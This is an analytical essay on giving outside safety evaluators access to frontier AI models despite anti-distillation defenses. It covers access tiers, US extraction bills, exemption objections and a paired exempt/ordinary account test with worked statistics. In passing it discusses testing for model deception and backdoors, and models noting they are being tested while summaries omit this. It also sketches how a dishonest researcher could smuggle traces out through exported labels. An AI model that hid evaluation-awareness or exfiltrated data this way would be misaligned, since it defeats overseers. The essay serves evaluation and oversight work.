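A tester who is protected from a ban still sees only what the API returns. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, lists minimum conditions for an external evaluation, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Under that condition, a study of how often a model refuses might need only its answers, while a study of whether it plans to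 deceive would need full traces. Charnock and colleagues object that the standard does not specify when each kind of access is necessary.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that a model's text outputs alone are often not enough to evaluate it. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so their results depend on how skillfully they choose them. The paper cites 2024 work by Casper and colleagues, which found text-only testing unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior). Evaluators who can see and change a model's internal calculations can search directly for conditions that bring out a dangerous ability. By fine-tuning the model, they can test whether safety training removed an ability or only suppressed it.

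Bucknall and Trager argued in 2023 for offering such tools through an API, so that researchers could use them while the weights stayed on the company's servers. The table sorts the tools by Charnock and colleagues' three depths of access and adds the distillation defenses that each could lift.

| Depth of access | Examples | Defenses it could lift |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (text only) | Full reasoning traces, a helpful-only model, safety classifiers switched off | Hidden reasoning, and some blocks and fallbacks |
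| Grey-box (some internals) | Token probabilities, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning on the researcher's data | Withheld probabilities, and watermarks if researchers can choose ordinary sampling |
| White-box (all internals) | Full access to activations (the model's internal calculations) and to gradients, which show how changing the weights would affect its output | No others |

Much of the access evaluators lose to distillation defenses is at the shallowest level, and a company could restore it without revealing anything about the model's internals. Even white-box access does not guarantee a high rate limit or protection from a mistaken ban, so an exemption has to specify both separately.

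Deeper access also gives a dishonest evaluator more to steal. Token probabilities can reveal a model's width, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. They believe companies can probably manage these risks with safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and supervised reading rooms. They argue by analogy and did not test the safeguards against anyone trying to copy a model.

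### What companies have offered

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reports that access still depends on what each developer is willing to give. It lists what outside assessors were known to have received: API testing, some unpublished documents, chains of thought, helpful-only models, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, compared with the 20 business days in the EU Code.

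In 2024 several companies had access programs that researchers could apply to, some with free credits, but Longpre and colleagues found that applicants often never learned that the company had rejected them. Credits pay for requests without changing what the API returns. Other programs give access to a specific tool or model. The watermark detectors from Anthropic and OpenAI help researchers trace text but do not give them answers without watermarks. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for partners who defend critical software, so studying deception would not have qualified a researcher for access.

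The contracts can also restrict research. Charnock and colleagues recommend nondisclosure agreements for sensitive material, and the EU Code requires evaluators to protect any commercial secrets they see. If an agreement forbade evaluators to describe a defense, they could not warn other teams that the defense distorts a common test. Other terms have protected a company's legal interests. For example, Meta's license for Llama 2 ended the access of anyone who used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

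### US policy on distillation

On April 23, 2026, the White House's science office published a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government will share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* describes NSTM-4 as a policy memo. It places no legal duty on researchers, so there is nothing to exempt them from. Michael Kratsios, who signed it, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, but that supports model builders and gives evaluators no special access.

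The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, could have more direct consequences. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a session on April 22. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged lawmakers to do so.

As introduced on April 15, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition applies only if the person also gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid training on the outputs. An ordinary evaluation doesn't meet this definition, because the evaluators don't train a model.

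The purpose of a researcher's requests is difficult to prove. The bill lets officials infer it from the requests' volume, structure and timing, from a concentration on specific capabilities, or from coordination between accounts. Evaluations often have all of these features. The bill excludes training that the model's owner permits, but has no separate exemption for research.

Some safety studies would also meet the bill's definition of an extraction attack. Suppose a British university trains a small model on Claude's answers to find out whether unsafe behavior carries over, and Anthropic's terms forbid this. The university could in principle appear on the bill's public list of attackers, even though Britain is not one of the bill's countries of concern, because the bill counts any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern". Officials could also consider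 trade restrictions and sanctions against it. An American university could not appear on the list, which covers only foreign persons.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants Congress to change the definition. Maldonado argues that federal sanctions should not depend on terms of service, which private companies write and often change, and that the definition should instead require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Maldonado also asks for explicit safe harbors for academic research and security testing, and for a public summary of the evidence against each listed organization. That summary would be particularly useful to a wrongly accused evaluator, since the government would probably rely on the AI companies' reports.

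A later proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The agency would have to distinguish attacks from the normal sharing of open models. It could use the same definition to distinguish attacks from external evaluations.

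### Targeting illegitimate access

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that the law should target how people gain access to a model and should not treat distillation itself as theft. Distillers mostly collect answers that any customer could get, rather than breaking in and taking the weights, and such answers are hard to protect as trade secrets. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, merely breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. False identities and attempts to get around a ban are more promising grounds for a case.

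This approach would suit most evaluators, who work under their own names on paid accounts. Unlike an exemption, it would not require anyone to decide who counts as a researcher. But it would protect evaluators only if the provider's bans were accurate. If a provider wrongly banned a doctoral student in the middle of a study, and the student finished it through a reseller, the student would have done what Sokhansanj wants the law to punish.

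One premise of Sokhansanj's July commentary has also weakened. Sokhansanj wrote that the trade-secret argument would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. OpenAI later described attempts in July to extract encrypted reasoning, and Javaheri and colleagues obtained full traces from Claude and GPT models. Stronger legal protection for traces would also expose researchers who test for leaks to legal risk, and a safe harbor would matter most to them.

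### Objections to exemptions

Results from an exempt account may be accurate but describe a system that the public never uses. The provider also knows which accounts belong to examiners and could give them better-behaved answers. A test of what someone could do with stolen weights does not need to match the public product, but a test of the product also needs results from an ordinary account. Comparing the two accounts would also help reveal special treatment. If the exempt account gave fewer dangerous answers than the ordinary one, the provider would have to explain how removing the defenses could have that effect.

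Exemptions also make replication harder, since only other exempt teams can repeat the work. The EU Code's glossary lists the use of publicly available APIs as one way to show that a result is reproducible. A provider can reduce the problem by granting the same access to a second, unconnected team and keeping the tested version available after an update. Researchers could develop their methods on an open-weight model, publish the prompts, grading program and full results, and use the exempt account only to check whether the finding holds for a closed model. Anyone could then repeat the open-model work, though it would not prove anything about the closed model.

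That approach depends on having good open models. Lambert warned in Interconnects that badly written rules against distillation could drive Chinese open-weight models out of the United States. He estimated that replacing them with American models that researchers actually use would take at least six months.

Another objection is that companies choose their own examiners. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff helped applicants get into its programs. This impression came from informal conversations in a small community, so it is weak evidence of favoritism, but it could still discourage criticism. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to them.

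Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities, public bodies or nonprofits decide which researchers get access. Each institution would choose its own researchers, receive API keys that the company could trace, and answer for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to its social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still pick only a few partners and leave out its critics. Independent researchers would also need an institution willing to vouch for them. The EU Code requires published selection criteria and evaluators who do not depend on the company financially, but the company still applies the criteria itself.

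The strongest security concern is that someone could steal or abuse an exempt account. Copiers already pose as academics, and an account that returned full traces would be more useful to them than an ordinary one. A usage cap limits the damage. The agent test described earlier makes 400,000 requests and produces 200 million tokens of output, about 1 percent of the 20-billion-token dataset behind Olmo 3. If full traces made the output five times as long, a copier would need about 20 accounts capped at that level to match the dataset. Caps work less well against a copier who wants a small amount of specialized material, such as traces from difficult cyberattacks.

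A secure room protects traces better. Researchers read the traces on the company's premises or run their own grading program inside a sealed computer system, and take out only the results. Suppose a team grades 10,000 traces of 2,000 tokens each, about 80 million characters in total, and exports ten yes-or-no labels per trace. The labels contain 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, so a dishonest researcher who encoded traces in them could smuggle out one or two as plain text, or perhaps ten with good compression.

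However, readers can't see the passages behind the labels. To check the labels, a second team would have to enter the room and grade the same traces, so the company would need to keep those traces. Charnock and colleagues also warn that supervising such access takes staff time, and that secure computer systems of this kind still require everyone involved to be online at once.

### The same test on an exempt and an ordinary account

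Researchers could measure how anti-distillation defenses affect a test's results by running the same test on an exempt account and a standard account, then publishing the difference. The exemption would switch off only the anti-distillation defenses. Safeguards against dangerous requests would stay on for both accounts, because otherwise the researchers could not tell which defenses had caused a difference.

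1. The team develops the prompts and grading rules on an open-weight model and fixes them before the test.
2. A partner institution sends each batch of prompts from an ordinary account. The exempt account sends the same batch soon afterward, with the same settings. The ordinary account goes first because the provider could otherwise recognize the examiners' prompts and switch its defenses off for them.
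3. Graders score the answers without knowing which account produced them.
4. The team publishes the results for both accounts, including blocks and fallbacks.

Suppose the team sends 2,000 dangerous requests and counts the harmful answers:

| | Ordinary account: harmful | Ordinary account: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Exempt account: harmful** | 70 | 50 |
| **Exempt account: not harmful** | 20 | 1,860 |

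The exempt account gave 120 harmful answers, or 6 percent, and the ordinary account gave 90, or 4.5 percent. The difference is 1.5 percentage points. Only the 70 prompts on which the accounts disagreed contribute to it. With b = 50, c = 20 and n = 2,000, its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.42 percentage points

The 95 percent range is therefore 0.7 to 2.3 points. If the accounts had received different prompts, the same rates would have given a range of 0.1 to 2.9 points. Some of the 70 disagreements are due to chance, and repeating the test on the exempt account would show how many to expect.

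Publishing the rates from both the exempt and ordinary accounts would make the study easier to replicate. A team without an exemption could repeat the ordinary run and should get about 4.5 percent. If it got 2 percent a few months later, a new exempt run could narrow down the cause. An exempt rate still near 6 percent would suggest that the distillation defenses had changed, while a similar drop would suggest a change in the model or in a safeguard that both accounts share. People trying to copy the model would learn the defenses' average effect but not which requests had triggered them.

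Researchers could also use the design to measure how much reasoning summaries leave out. The provider would have to supply the full trace and the summary of the same answer, because two separate answers would have different traces. If the model mentioned being tested in 400 traces and 240 of their summaries included the remark, the summaries would preserve 60 percent of such remarks. Another team that found such remarks in 12 percent of ordinary summaries could then estimate a true rate of about 20 percent, if the model and the summarizer had not changed and the summarizer never invented such remarks. The full traces could stay in a secure room, since the researchers with access would need to export only the counts.

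The ordinary account in this test would be atypical because few customers send 2,000 dangerous requests. That volume alone might trigger a defense that most people never encounter. The 1.5-point difference would therefore measure the defenses' effect on a safety test, and their effect on other customers could be much smaller. If the provider restricted the ordinary account partway through, the team should report the results from before and after the restriction separately.
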